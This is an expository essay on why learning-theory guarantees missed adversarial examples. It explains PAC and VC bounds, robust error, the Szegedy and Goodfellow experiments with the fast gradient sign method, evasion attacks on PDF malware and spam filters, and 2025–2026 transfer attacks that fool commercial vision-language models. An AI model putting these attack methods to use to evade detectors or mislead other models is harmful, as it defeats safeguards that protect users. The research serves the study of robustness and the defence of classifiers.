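# Adversarial examples and learning theory: a failure explained only after it was found

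## What does a generalization guarantee promise, and what does it leave out?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs into kinds of animal. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. In 2013 researchers reported that image classifiers with high test scores gave wrong answers after changes to the images that were too small to notice. Statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies when a program trained on examples will do well on new ones, had by then produced about four decades of theorems. These theorems had neither predicted the failure nor ruled it out, because of what they assume and which quantity they bound.

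### From examples to a guarantee

A classifier receives an image as a list $x$ of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. Each image has a correct label $y$. A learning algorithm takes a training set $S$ of $m$ labelled examples and picks a classifier $h$ from some class $H$, such as all rules that separate two categories with a straight line, or all settings of the weights in a neural network of a given shape. Engineers then evaluate $h$ on a test set of labelled examples that the algorithm has never processed.

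One assumption ties the two batches together. Some probability distribution $D$ generates pairs $(x,y)$, and every training and test example comes from $D$, independently of all the others. Statisticians abbreviate this to i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed". Nobody has to know what $D$ looks like. The quantity of interest is the standard error of $h$, the probability that it mislabels a fresh example:

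$$L_D(h) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,h(x)\neq y\,].$$

The easiest guarantee concerns the test set. If the test examples played no part in the choice of $h$, its error on them is an average of independent trials, which quickly approaches the standard error as the number of examples grows. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014) shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error on $m$ test examples is within $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2m)}$ of the standard error. For 10,000 test images and 95 percent confidence, that is 1.4 percentage points, however complicated the classifier is.

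The training score is harder to trust, because the algorithm chose $h$ to do well on those examples. Theorists study this problem using the framework of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A class $H$ is PAC learnable if there is an algorithm and a number of examples $m(\varepsilon,\delta)$ such that, for every distribution on which some member of $H$ makes no errors, the algorithm uses that many examples to output, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a classifier whose standard error is at most $\varepsilon$. The smallest such number is the sample complexity of the class.

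For a finite class the proof is short. A classifier with standard error above $\varepsilon$ classifies $m$ independent examples all correctly with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is less than $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are at most $|H|$ such classifiers, so the chance that at least one of them makes no mistakes is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives $m = \ln(|H|/\delta)/\varepsilon$. With a million candidate classifiers, a target error of 1 percent and 95 percent confidence, about 1,700 examples are enough.

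Real classes rarely contain a perfect classifier, so the "agnostic" version of the definition requires only that the output's standard error be within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest in $H$. Proofs of such guarantees usually rely on uniform convergence. A class has this property if, given enough training examples, all its classifiers simultaneously have training error close to their standard error, with high probability. This includes the classifier the algorithm picks, even though it picks after seeing the training data.

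Most interesting classes are infinite, so counting their members doesn't help. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis replaced the count with what is now called the VC dimension. A class shatters a set of points if, for each way of assigning two labels to those points, some member of the class produces that assignment. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For example, the class of cut-offs on a number line, where everything below the cut-off counts as positive, has VC dimension 1. It shatters any single point but no pair, since no cut-off makes the right-hand point positive and the left-hand one negative. Upright rectangles in the plane have VC dimension 4, and linear rules on $n$ coordinates have $n+1$. The number of adjustable parameters is often a fair guide to the VC dimension but can be badly wrong. A family of sine waves with a single adjustable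 frequency shatters sets of any size.

For problems with two labels, a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Once $m$ exceeds the VC dimension $d$, the class can produce only about $m^d$ different labellings of $m$ points instead of all $2^m$, and something like the counting argument for finite classes works again. The result is the standard generalization bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

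$$L_D(h) \;\le\; L_S(h) + \sqrt{C\,\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{m}},$$

where $L_S(h)$ is the training error and $C$ is a fixed constant. The gap between training error and standard error is thus of order $\sqrt{d/m}$. MNIST, a much-used collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. For a linear rule that separates two groups of digits, $d$ is 785 and $\sqrt{d/m}$ comes to 0.11. Getting that down to 0.011 would take 6 million images.

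The bound is distribution-free, meaning that it holds for every distribution $D$. This is a strong guarantee, but it is easy to mistake for a guarantee about every input.

### An average over one distribution

Standard error weights each region of the input space by how often $D$ produces inputs there. Regions where $D$ almost never produces inputs contribute almost nothing to the error, whatever the classifier does in them, and they make up nearly all of the space. For example, there are about $10^{1888}$ possible 784-pixel images with 256 levels of grey, and hardly any of them look like digits.

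An attacker can search those regions. Goodfellow (2018) pointed out in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a lecture on machine learning security, that attackers break both parts of the i.i.d. assumption. The inputs are no longer identically distributed, because the attacker picks unusual ones. They are also no longer independent, because an attacker who has found one input that the classifier gets wrong can send it repeatedly. The attacker doesn't need to alter an input to do this. If a classifier errs on one natural input in a million, an attacker who finds such an input can make it fail every time.

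The distribution can also change without an attacker. Mądry and Kolter began their tutorial *Adversarial Robustness* by observing that performance is usually measured as the fraction of mistakes in testing, but people use classifiers on distributions that differ from the training distribution. Learning theorists knew this, since their theorems explicitly assume that the two distributions are the same. But they could not use the theorems to estimate how many more mistakes a classifier would make when the distribution changed, or how small a departure from $D$ would cause them.

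### Robust error and adversarial training

To make the question mathematical one has to fix which changes the adversary may make. The perturbation set $P(x)$ of an input $x$ contains the altered versions that the adversary can choose from. Most work defines it by a distance. If $u$ is the list of changes to the separate coordinates, the two common choices are

$$\|u\|_\infty = \max_i |u_i| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|u\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i u_i^2}\,,$$

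and $P(x)$ then consists of all $x+u$ whose distance from $x$ is at most some radius $r$. Under the first, the $\ell_\infty$ distance, the adversary may change every pixel, but none by more than $r$. The second, the $\ell_2$ distance, is ordinary straight-line length, and the adversary may spend the whole budget on a few pixels.

The choice matters more than it may seem to. The point of a small radius is that the altered image should keep its label, so that nobody has to pay people to label every attack. Goodfellow compared distances between MNIST digits, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. A certain 4 and a certain 9 lay only 2.83 apart in $\ell_2$ distance, whereas random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel, which left a 4 perfectly legible, moved it by 4.8. An $\ell_2$ radius wide enough to include the harmless noise would therefore include changes of digit. In $\ell_\infty$ distance the order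 is the right way round: 0.3 for the noise, and at least 0.76 between the images of different digits in the comparison. (He had left out the 1s, many of which look like 7s.)

Goodfellow himself regards such sets as a toy for basic research, with little bearing on how a real attacker would behave, and he prefers a wider definition of "adversarial example" that covers any input designed to cause a mistake. Theorists have mostly stayed with the toy, since it allows an exact definition. The robust error of $h$ is the probability that the perturbation set of a fresh example contains at least one input that $h$ gets wrong:

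$$R(h) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,h(x')\neq y \text{ for some } x'\in P(x)\,].$$

The unaltered input belongs to its own perturbation set, so robust error is never smaller than standard error.

The definition suggests a way to train. Robust empirical risk minimization chooses from $H$ the classifier with the fewest robust errors on the training set, where an example counts as an error if any member of its perturbation set fools the classifier. For neural networks this is too hard to do exactly, and engineers use an approximation, adversarial training. They replace the count of errors with a smooth loss $\ell$, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability, and look for weights $\theta$ that solve

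$$\min_\theta \;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \;\max_{x'\in P(x_i)} \ell(h_\theta(x'),y_i).$$

In practice, adversarial training alternates between two steps, as Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) describe in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. An attack searches the perturbation set of each training example for a version with high loss, and the optimizer then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on that version. The search has to start again after every adjustment because the network has changed, which makes adversarial training slower than ordinary training. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used an early form that weighted the loss on the clean example and the loss on a single perturbed copy equally.

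### Ten thousand weak clues

A simplified version of a model from Tsipras and colleagues shows how far apart standard error and robust error can be, and readers can check the answer by hand.

Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let the input have 10,000 coordinates. Each coordinate is $0.05\,y$ plus independent noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Guessing the label from the sign of a single coordinate succeeds only 52 percent of the time, but a classifier can add up all the coordinates and use the sign of the sum. The label contributes $500\,y$ to the sum. The noise partly cancels, so its standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of coordinates, to 100. The classifier therefore errs only when the noise is more than 5 standard deviations in the direction opposite the label, which happens about 3 times in 10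 million.

An adversary now moves each coordinate by 0.1 against the label. The change is a tenth of the noise in that coordinate, too small to detect by looking at one coordinate. But the shifts all point the same way, so in the sum they add up to $-1{,}000\,y$. This takes the signal from $+500\,y$ to $-500\,y$, or minus 5 standard deviations, and the classifier is now wrong on all but about 3 inputs in 10 million.

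Dimension does the work here. With $n$ coordinates the signal is $0.05\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations and the attack subtracts $0.1\sqrt{n}$, so both grow together:

| Coordinates | Signal before attack | Signal after attack | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 31% | 69% |
| 2,500 | 2.5 | −2.5 | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| 10,000 | 5 | −5 | 0.00003% | 99.99997% |

Increasing the dimension makes the classifier nearly perfect on ordinary inputs, but it also lets the adversary fool it nearly every time. Random changes of the same size have almost no effect. If each coordinate independently moves up or down by 0.1 with equal probability, the moves mostly cancel, and the error rate rises from about 2.9 to about 3.3 in 10 million. An engineer who tested the classifier by adding random noise would therefore conclude that it was very robust.

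Goodfellow and colleagues gave the general form of the argument for linear rules. If the weights have average magnitude $a$, a change of at most $r$ per coordinate can move the output by $r\,a\,n$. This grows with the dimension $n$, while the $\ell_\infty$ size of the change stays at $r$. On real images, such a shift raised the error of a linear rule that told 3s from 7s from 1.6 percent to 99 percent.

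In the example so far, moving the mean of every coordinate from $0.05$ to $-0.05$ makes members of one class statistically identical to members of the other. No classifier could resist that, and one may fairly doubt whether the old label is still right. Adding one more coordinate, $x_0$, that equals the label, $+1$ or $-1$, answers this objection. (In the original model this coordinate is sometimes wrong, which makes the conclusions harsher.) A shift of 0.1 cannot change the sign of $x_0$, so the true label can still be read from it after the attack, and a classifier that uses $x_0$ alone has zero standard error and zero robust error.

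There are now two linear rules, one that uses $x_0$ and one that sums the other coordinates. Both will almost certainly score 100 percent on 10,000 test examples; the summing rule has about a 0.3 percent chance of making even one mistake. Minimizing training error gives almost no basis for choosing between them. Yet the first rule has a robust error of 0, and the summing rule has a robust error of very nearly 1. A low standard error therefore places no upper limit on robust error, even when a robust classifier exists and is as simple as the fragile one.

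Linear rules on 10,001 coordinates have VC dimension 10,002, so with 100 million training examples $\sqrt{d/m}$ is 0.01, and the generalization bound holds for both rules. The adversary does not make the bound false, because the bound covers only draws from $D$ and the altered inputs are not draws from $D$. Under $D$, an input with $x_0=+1$ has a positive sum except about 3 times in 10 million, and these exceptions account for all of the summing rule's standard error. The adversary produces such an exception every time. More data from $D$ would give a more precise estimate of the summing rule's standard error but would not change its robust error.

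Theorists could have replaced standard error with robust error in the definition of PAC learning, and later did, but hardly anyone had a reason to try before 2013. The classical theorems do not automatically carry over to the new definition.

### Bounds that were empty even for standard error

In the linear example, the classical bound is informative once the sample is large. It was not informative for the neural networks in which adversarial examples were discovered. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) took CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, and replaced every training label with a random one. A network with about 1.6 million weights learned the random labels perfectly, but its accuracy on the test set was 9.8 percent, about what guessing would give. With the true labels, the same network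 also fitted the training set perfectly and reached between 86 and 89 percent on the test set, depending on which of the usual aids to generalization were used.

The gap between training and test error was about 90 percentage points in one case and 11 to 14 in the other, with the same class of networks and the same training method. A bound that depends only on the class has to cover both cases, so it can't guarantee a gap smaller than about 90 points. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with $2n+k$ weights can produce any labelling of $n$ points in $k$ dimensions. Its VC dimension $d$ is therefore at least $n$, and on a training set of size $m = n$, $\sqrt{d/m}$ is at least 1. No classifier has an error above 1, so such a bound carries no information, and theorists call it vacuous. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, a paper of August 2026, still treats the experiment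 as evidence that deep networks generalize well on natural data although they lack a simple class of models, even in an effective sense.

Theorists tried to improve the bounds by measuring properties of the trained network, such as how far its weights had moved during training, instead of properties of the whole class. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested these newer bounds on networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 trained on MNIST. The older kind of bound, of order depth times width over $\sqrt{m}$ for $m$ training images, comes to about 21 for 60,000 images, on a quantity that cannot exceed 1, but it shrinks as $m$ grows. The newer bounds rose at least as fast as $m^{0.68}$, while the test error fell roughly as $m^{-0.43}$.

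They then built a case in which uniform convergence provably fails. Each input has a few coordinates that carry the label and many that carry only noise, and a linear classifier trained by gradient descent picks up both. On fresh inputs the memorized noise averages out and the error is tiny. But reversing the sign of all the noise in the training set produces a set that is statistically just like a fresh sample, and the classifier gets every item in it wrong. A uniform bound has to hold for nearly all samples and for all the classifiers that training might produce, so it must allow for such pairings of classifier and sample, and even the tightest version is close to 1. The proof covers two-sided bounds, the kind that existing techniques deliver, and leaves open whether explicit penalties on the weights would prevent the failure.

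For large networks, the theory gave no useful bound on standard error, and even a useful one would not have limited robust error. The rule that sums 10,000 coordinates, for example, has a good bound on its standard error, yet an adversary can make it fail almost every time.

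## What did the experiments of 2013 and 2014 find?

To defeat the rule that sums 10,000 coordinates, an adversary has to know which way to push each one. Nobody can read such directions off the weights of a neural network, but a computer can search for them. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, ran this search in the paper that introduced the term "adversarial examples". For an image $x$ of $n$ pixel values between 0 and 1, and a wrong label $l$ of their choice, they looked for the smallest change $u$ that makes the network $h$ answer $l$:

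$$\min_u \;\|u\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad h(x+u)=l \quad\text{and}\quad x+u\in[0,1]^n.$$

The last condition keeps every pixel within its valid range. The condition on the label is awkward, because the answer stays the same until it suddenly flips, which gives a search nothing to follow. They therefore replaced it with a penalty:

$$\min_u \; c\,\|u\|_2 + \ell(h(x+u),\,l) \quad\text{subject to}\quad x+u\in[0,1]^n.$$

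Here $\ell$ is the training loss, with $l$ in place of the correct label. An optimizer can lower this sum by following its gradient, much as in training, but it changes the pixels and keeps the weights fixed. A larger $c$ favours smaller changes, so they varied $c$ to find the smallest change that still produced $l$. The search can miss the true minimum, so the distances they reported are upper limits on it.

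### Small changes and heavy noise

They tested the search on small networks for MNIST digits, on AlexNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 ImageNet categories, and on a network with about a billion parameters that had learned from 10 million unlabelled YouTube images. It succeeded on every image they tried. They got AlexNet to label a range of photographs "ostrich". Over 64 examples, the average change was 0.0065 per pixel value (root mean square), or less than two grey levels out of 255.

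The MNIST experiments give the fullest numbers. Weight decay, in the table below, is a penalty on large weights during training.

| Classifier | Test error | Average change that reduced accuracy to 0% |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, light weight decay | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, very heavy weight decay | 20% | 0.14 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |

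The network with layers of 100 units classified all its training images correctly, but changes averaging 0.058 made it misclassify every one. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors on those images, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 5 percent. At a standard deviation of 1, about 17 times the adversarial change, people could hardly read the digits, yet the network still labeled 51 percent correctly. Heavy weight decay more than doubled the change the search needed, but the resulting classifier got a fifth of ordinary test digits wrong.

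The digits are weaker evidence than the photographs that the changes can be invisible. A change of 0.058 per pixel over 784 pixels has an $\ell_2$ length of 1.6, more than half the distance of 2.83 between Goodfellow's 4 and his 9.

### Networks that share no training images

Szegedy and colleagues found that many images built to fool one network also fooled another, which should be rare if adversarial examples came from quirks of a single network. The network with 100-unit layers misclassified 20 percent of the images made for the network with 200-unit layers, while the larger network misclassified only 6.6 percent of those made for the smaller one.

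Both networks had learned from the same images, so they might have shared mistakes specific to that sample. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training images into halves and trained a network of the same design on each. They altered the test images until the first network got all of them wrong, then gave them to the second. Its error rate was 5.9 percent, against 2.4 percent under random noise of the same size. When they enlarged every change to 0.1 per pixel, keeping its direction, the second network got 43 percent wrong, against 2.7 percent for random noise of 0.1. The first network got 27 percent wrong when given images with enlarged changes made for the second.

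The low figure before stretching is unsurprising, because a minimal change stops just past one network's boundary between two labels, and another network's boundary may lie slightly further out. The stretched changes are no longer small, with an $\ell_2$ length of 2.8, but random noise of the same length had almost no effect, so the difference must come from the direction of the change. Overfitting to particular images can't explain this, since the two networks had no training images in common.

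*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and colleagues, 2023) later isolated what networks share by averaging, for each of 200 photographs, the changes that an attack found on 270 different networks. The change to each pixel value was then set at 0.02 up or down. Four test networks classified 81.8 percent of the original photographs correctly. Changes made on a single network lowered this to 63.3 percent, even though that network was one of the four, while the averaged changes lowered it to 13.2 percent. A single network's changes look like noise to people, but the averaged ones often showed an outline of the object. Participants who saw only the averaged change picked the photograph's category from a list of 20 with 80.7 percent accuracy. At least part of what transfers between networks is therefore connected with the object in the picture.

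### A bound of 792,792

Szegedy and colleagues also calculated how unstable AlexNet could possibly be. A layer has Lipschitz constant $L_k$ if inputs at distance $d$ from each other always produce outputs at most $L_k d$ apart. Most layers multiply their input by a matrix and then set negative values to zero. The second step never moves two points further apart, so the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector serves as $L_k$. These factors multiply from layer to layer. For AlexNet's eight layers they come to

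$$2.75\times 10\times 7\times 7.5\times 11\times 3.12\times 4\times 4 = 792{,}792.$$

A small product would have proved that no adversarial examples exist within some distance of a confidently classified image, but this one is too large to prove this. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the smallest possible change to an ordinary digital image is one grey level in one pixel, which has length 1/255. The bound allows that change to move the network's outputs by about 3,100.

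Szegedy and colleagues made clear that large bounds, like those for AlexNet, do not imply that adversarial examples exist. A change to the input would reach the bound only if every layer stretched it as much as that layer can, and the change that the first layer stretches most may come out in a direction that the second hardly stretches. The evidence for the failure came from the search, and the calculation showed only that the layer-by-layer measurements of the weights did not rule it out.

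### Rare pockets or broad regions?

The search had contradicted an assumption that researchers seldom stated. They had debated how deep networks generalize far from their training examples, for instance to the same object from a new viewpoint, but they assumed that a network would give the correct label a high probability for every image within some small enough radius of a training image. Szegedy and colleagues called this a smoothness assumption, noted that many older methods rely on it, and concluded that it does not hold for deep networks.

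They end their paper by asking how a network can do so well on test images when nearly all of them lie close to images it gets wrong. They guessed that adversarial examples are extremely improbable, so a test set almost never contains one, yet dense, as the rational numbers are among the real numbers, so there is one near virtually every test image. They added that they did not have a deep understanding of how often adversarial examples occur.

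The first half of the guess is compatible with a low standard error, but the second half can't be literally true. A dense set would have members in every ball around every image, however small. But a network's outputs vary continuously with its input, so if the correct label scores strictly higher than every other label at some image, it also does so throughout a small ball around that image.

A year later Goodfellow and colleagues rejected the picture of pockets altogether. They started from the many small changes that add up in a linear rule and proposed that neural networks fail for the same reason. Engineers build networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. If the loss is close to linear around $x$, nobody needs a long search to find a damaging change. With a limit of $r$ per pixel, the best move is to shift each pixel by the full $r$ in whichever direction raises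 the loss:

$$u = r\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(h(x),y)\big).$$

This is the fast gradient sign method, which needs one gradient calculation per image where the earlier search needed many. With $r=0.25$ on MNIST, it made a linear classifier misclassify 99.9 percent of the images. A maxout network, whose units output the largest of several linear functions, got 89.4 percent wrong and assigned an average probability of 97.6 percent to its wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, a maxout network got 87 percent wrong at $r=0.1$. The MNIST change was large, a quarter of the brightness range, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it was acceptable because MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank paper and people read the altered digits without difficulty. A much smaller change, the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image, changed how GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time, classified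 one ImageNet photograph.

They also moved a digit steadily along the direction the method gave and recorded the network's score for each label. The scores rose and fell in nearly straight lines, and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range of distances, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in rare pockets. The linear classifiers in the 2013 table also fit the new explanation, since the lightly penalized one failed at almost the same distance as the networks. A test on networks of radial basis functions fits it too. Their units respond only near a fixed point and are far from linear. These networks got 55.4 percent of the altered digits wrong, but their average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2 percent.

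Linearity could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. A change only has to point roughly along the gradient and be large enough, so one change can work on several networks with similar gradients. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that networks trained on the same task come to resemble the same linear classifier and therefore make the same mistakes. They gave images that had fooled the maxout network to a linear classifier and a radial basis network. When the linear classifier also misclassified an image, it chose the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6 percent of the time. For the radial basis network, the figure was 54.3 percent. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that the hypothesis does not account for all the shared mistakes. The experiments are good evidence that near-linear behaviour is enough to cause the failure, but a network could be vulnerable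 for other reasons too.

### Attacks on malware detectors

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) published an attack of this kind three months before Szegedy and colleagues did. They presented it in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* at a conference in Prague in September 2013. Goodfellow regards the two discoveries as concurrent, and his earliest written record of Szegedy's work is an e-mail from 2012.

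Biggio's group worked in computer security, where the adversary is a person trying to get a file past a filter. Their classifiers compute a score $g$, which is positive for inputs they consider malicious, and the attacker starts from a malicious input $x$ and solves

$$\min_{x'} \; g(x') \quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x',x)\le d_{\max}$$

by following the gradient of $g$ downhill. Where Szegedy and colleagues looked for the nearest wrong answer, Biggio and colleagues fixed a distance and looked for the most confident wrong answer within it.

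"Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time" (2013) illustrated its method on MNIST by making a linear support vector machine, a classifier that puts its boundary as far as it can from the examples on either side, mistake a 3 for a 7. The changes to the pixels could total 5,000 grey levels, or 19.6 if each pixel is measured from 0 to 1. This was a large change, since Goodfellow later found two different digits only 19.9 apart by the same measure. When the search included a term that drew it towards genuine 7s, the result looked like a mixture of the two digits.

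Their main experiment tested detectors of malicious PDF files. The detectors counted how often each of about 100 keywords appeared in a file's structure. An attacker can easily add keywords but can't safely remove them, so the attack was only allowed to increase the counts. The linear detector, set to raise a false alarm on 0.5 percent of harmless files, missed nearly all the malicious ones after 5 to 10 additions. Attackers who could not inspect the detector did almost as well with an early form of transfer, in which they trained a substitute on 100 files that the detector had labelled and then attacked the substitute.

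Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade than support vector machines, because their score was almost flat around most malicious files and the gradient gave the search no direction. The search found many more evasions with the extra term, which pulled it towards harmless files. An attack may therefore fail only because the search got stuck, even when the classifier can be evaded.

The digit experiment published in 2013 attacked a linear classifier, and the nonlinear classifiers in that paper were PDF detectors. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field by Biggio and Roli, nevertheless credits this work with the first adversarial examples on MNIST against nonlinear classifiers. Biggio and colleagues published gradient attacks on neural networks earlier than Szegedy and colleagues, who showed that the changes could be too small to see and that the examples could transfer between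 networks trained on separate data.

### Undefended models in 2025 and 2026

Image models have changed a great deal since AlexNet, but ordinary training still leaves them open to these attacks. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, attacked standard ImageNet classifiers while changing no value by more than 4 grey levels out of 255 and keeping the sum of all changes to at most 5,100 grey levels. Biggio and colleagues allowed a similar total for a digit of 784 pixels, whereas a photograph at the usual input size has about 150,000 values. One attack still succeeded on 85 percent of the images that ResNet-50, a convolutional network, had classified correctly, and on 67 percent for ViT-B/16, which uses the newer transformer design.

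Size alone does not make a model safer. *Dithering Defense* (2026) reports tests on three sizes of DINOv2, a family of image models that learn without labels. The strongest attack, limited to changing each pixel value by at most 3 grey levels, reduced the scores of all three undefended models to near zero. The largest had scored 89 percent on unaltered images.

A weak attack can hide a network's vulnerability, as the flat regions of Biggio's networks did. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked 42 pretrained image models, first with searches of 10 steps and then with 200. ViT-B/16 kept 60.1 percent of its correct answers against the short search and 8.4 percent against the long one. Seventeen of the models lost at least 20 percentage points between the two, though the small model DINO ViT-S/16 lost only 2. A single step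 would do the most damage possible if the models were linear around each image, so the gap also shows that the 2014 account is incomplete for current networks. The survival rates do not fairly measure how robust these models are, because Huang and colleagues chose limits on the image changes small enough that some correct answers would survive. In one version of the test, the limit was 0.375 of a grey level.

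Some results are milder. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) compares two open models that take both images and text. Both lost accuracy under attack, but Llama 3.2 Vision's loss levelled off at about 10 percentage points as the attack made larger changes.

Companies keep the weights of their leading models secret, so an outside attacker has to rely on transfer. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered images using only three openly available models, then showed them to ten commercial ones, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. An attack counted as a success if a language model judged that the commercial model's description matched a different picture, chosen in advance. The average success rate was 77.1 percent with changes of up to 16 grey levels, and 47.7 percent with changes of up to 8, which were tested on six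 of the models. In an example from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described an altered picture of a panda as a dog.

People can sometimes spot changes of this size. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), participants judged that about 30 percent of the images with changes of up to 16 grey levels had been altered. The commercial models did not reliably resist attacks better when they reasoned for longer. Nie and colleagues' attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 64 percent of the time with no reasoning and 70 percent of the time with high reasoning effort.

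## Had anyone foreseen the failure before 2013?

When Szegedy and colleagues published their results, learning theorists had been studying adversaries for 28 years, and computer security researchers had been fooling spam filters for nearly a decade. Two theorists had defined robust error for one kind of adversary and proved a generalization bound for that error. But none of these researchers had predicted that accurate image classifiers would misclassify nearly every image after a tiny change to it.

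### Errors planted in the training data

The first adversaries in learning theory tampered with training data. Leslie Valiant, who introduced PAC learning, proposed a model of malicious noise in 1985, as *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) recounts. Michael Kearns and Ming Li analysed the model in 1993. In it, each training example is a genuine draw from $D$ with probability $1-\eta$. Otherwise, an adversary can choose any input and any label to make the algorithm fail.

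*Sample efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* shows that once $\eta$ reaches $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, no algorithm can learn a nontrivial class to accuracy $\varepsilon$, however many examples it gets. If the target error is 1 percent, the adversary needs to control slightly less than 1 percent of the examples. To see why, suppose two rules disagree on a single input, which $D$ produces with probability $\varepsilon$. Correctly labelled copies of that input make up a fraction $(1-\eta)\varepsilon$ of the training set, and the adversary adds copies with the opposite label, which make up a fraction $\eta$. When $\eta=\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, the two fractions are equal, so the training data look the same whichever rule is correct and the algorithm can only guess.

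This adversary acts only during training. The classifier's error is then measured on unaltered draws from $D$, so the theorems concern standard error and do not cover changes to test inputs.

### Evading spam filters

Spammers gave researchers a practical reason to study altered test inputs. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. Their filter, a linear classifier called naive Bayes, scores each word by how much more often it appears in spam than in other mail, adds up the scores, and blocks the message if the total is too high. Each change to the message carries a penalty, and the spammer looks for the version with the lowest total penalty that the filter lets through. Szegedy and colleagues later posed the same problem for images, with $\ell_2$ distance as the penalty.

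Dalvi and colleagues tested the attack on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. The filter originally missed 94 spam messages. When the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, it missed all 481, and when the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, it missed 408. A filter that anticipated the added words missed only 93 and blocked no legitimate mail, but its designers had supplied it with the spammer's costs and strategy. When both sides kept adapting, they never reached a stable state. The filter came to treat the added words as signs of spam, so the spammer stopped using them, and after a while the filter treated them as harmless again.

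Whereas that spammer knew exactly how the filter worked, Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, considered an attacker who can only send messages and observe which ones get through. They contrasted this problem with PAC learning, since it involves no distribution over inputs and the attacker only has to find one low-cost input that gets through, rather than learn the whole boundary between spam and other mail. For linear classifiers with continuous features, they proved that the attacker can find an input that costs at most $1+\varepsilon$ times the minimum, using a number of queries polynomial in the size of the problem. For binary features that all cost the same to change, they proved the same with a factor of 2.

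They then used a list of 23,000 English words to attack two linear filters, naive Bayes and a maximum entropy model, trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. Getting past naive Bayes took a median of 23 word changes and 261,000 test messages. Getting past the maximum entropy model took a median of 10 word changes and 119,000 test messages. These medians exclude the runs in which the attacker found no word that made a difference, which were 16 percent of runs against naive Bayes and 28 percent against the maximum entropy model.

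By 2005 there was a theorem about how easily an attacker can fool a linear classifier. It did not suggest that tiny changes would be enough, because these researchers measured an attack by the total of its changes to all coordinates. Suppose a linear rule has weights $w_i$ and an input's score exceeds the threshold by $g$. The smallest total change that reaches the threshold is $g/\max_i|w_i|$, all of it in the coordinate with the largest weight. If an attack is measured instead by its largest change to any one coordinate, the minimum is $g/\sum_i|w_i|$. For the rule that sums 10,000 coordinates, $g$ is typically 500 and every weight is 1, so the minimum is 500 by the first measure and 0.05 by the second. The noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, so the rule seems almost impossible to fool by the first measure but has hardly any protection by the second. The second measure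 makes little sense for words, which are either in a message or not.

### Deleted features and a bound on robust error

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, applied the idea of a worst-case adversary to images. They wanted classifiers that would still work if some inputs went missing, for instance because pixels in a camera had died. Their adversary can set as many as $K$ features of each example to zero. Against a linear rule with weights $w$, it deletes the $K$ features that contribute most to the correct answer, those with the largest $y\,w_jx_j$. Globerson and Roweis trained the rule to minimize an upper bound on the number of errors after these deletions, plus a penalty on large weights. This is an early form of adversarial training in which the perturbations are deletions. Because the rule is linear, a computer can find the exact optimum.

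Globerson and Roweis tested their method on pairs of MNIST digits, with 50 training images per digit. Their pictures show digits after an adversary has deleted 50 of the 784 pixels. A 5 turns into something like a 3, an 8 into a 5, and a 9 into a 7. People can see these changes and might well agree with the classifier's new answer. The error rates they reported came from deleting pixels at random, and on that test their method lost less accuracy than an ordinary support vector machine. They did not report how often an adversary who chose the pixels could fool the ordinary classifier, which was the measurement that mattered in 2013.

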